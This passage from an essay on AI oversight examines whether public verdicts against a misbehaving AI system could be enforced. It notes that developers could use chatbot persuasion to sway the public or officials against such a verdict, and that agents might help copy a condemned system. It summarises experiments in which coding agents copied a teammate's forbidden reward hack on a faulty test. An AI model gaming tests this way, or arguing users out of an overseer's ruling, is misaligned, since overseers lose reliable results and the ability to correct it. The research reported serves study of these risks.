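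In the earlier example, resistance needs 30 percent of people and 35 percent are ready to join. If covert persuasion reduced that readiness by 1 point, 34 percent would still be ready, and resistance could still succeed. If a quarter of the public had an open conversation that reduced their readiness by 21 points, the total would fall by about 5 points, to just under the 30 percent needed. A developer would therefore have to reach a great many people soon after the verdict. How easily AI changes views on an economic policy is also only a rough guide to how easily it could talk someone out of a strike or a boycott.

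But users might start the conversation themselves. Someone who hears that an overseer has condemned a chatbot may well ask that chatbot whether the finding is fair, and end up debating the verdict with it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build these systems can decide which positions the systems argue for. A developer could also arrange long conversations with a dozen officials more easily than with a quarter of the public, so a small audience may be more exposed to this kind of persuasion.

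### When AI agents are part of the audience

AI agents may themselves have to act on a verdict. If they write a company's software or run its data centres, they could help stop a misbehaving system or copy it.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied copying in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one test of their code was faulty and would reject a correct solution. The instructions forbade them to write code designed only to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In one experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents who could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

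Condemning the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the shared record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's attempt. One explanation is that the record showed agents how to cheat. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so the forbidden code was the only example that passed. Overseers may face a similar problem if other agents can learn a trick from a detailed verdict condemning it.

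Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially early on. In networks of 256 agents, warnings that the test was faulty held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when the honest agents said nothing. In another experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But if the record had already accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated even after a warning, compared with 20 percent when the record gave no label. A warning was therefore much less effective after a wrong verdict than before any verdict.

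The models also differed. Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. All the tasks involved programming, so agents may behave differently when a verdict concerns something else. Vaid also tested only whether agents would obey a rule themselves. Joining a boycott requires more, because each participant has to give something up to punish someone else.

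Groups of agents seem slow to adopt that kind of rule for themselves. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, had six agents based on the same model play several games. In one, contributions to a common pool grew by half and the surviving players shared the pool equally. An agent could also pay one token to take three from another. Every ten turns, the agents proposed rules and voted on them. In 30 runs across the games, they never proposed that members should pay to punish one another. A computer search through many sets of rules did find such a rule. Groups that had to follow the rules it found scored 0.47 on a measure of stability, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own.

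Niranjani and colleagues think self-governing groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members. But one of the agents' own rules set a 5 percent penalty for contributing too little, so they weren't against every sanction. They may have been saving their tokens, because anyone who paid to punish others became poorer, and an overseer eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds. When the experimenters changed the game so that contributions destroyed value, the imposed rules from the search still made agents contribute and punish, and those groups did worst.

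An older experiment shows that agents can learn to enforce a public verdict when they gain from doing so. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained agents to gather berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect so late that groups without a rule never learned to avoid it. In other groups, any agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared to the others in a different colour. Agents gained 15 points for punishing a marked agent and lost 20 for punishing an unmarked one. The groups first learned to punish offenders and then to avoid the berry. Punishment became reliably accurate when the experimenters also banned a harmless berry, probably because the extra rule gave agents more practice.

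The change of colour worked like a ruling from the classification institution in Hadfield and Weingast's theory, which Köster and colleagues drew on. But Köster's team supplied the verdicts and set the rewards for enforcing them, so the agents never faced the buyers' problem of why they should make a sacrifice for someone else.

Whoever trains and instructs AI agents will often decide what they gain or lose by acting on a verdict. The Russian generals hesitated in 1993 partly because they doubted the obedience of their troops, who could form views independently of Yeltsin. A developer that trained the agents in its own data centres would have much more control over how they responded to a verdict against it. Its customers could use agents from another company, and a government could require all agents to heed certain overseers, though it would have to impose that rule while it could still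 make developers comply.
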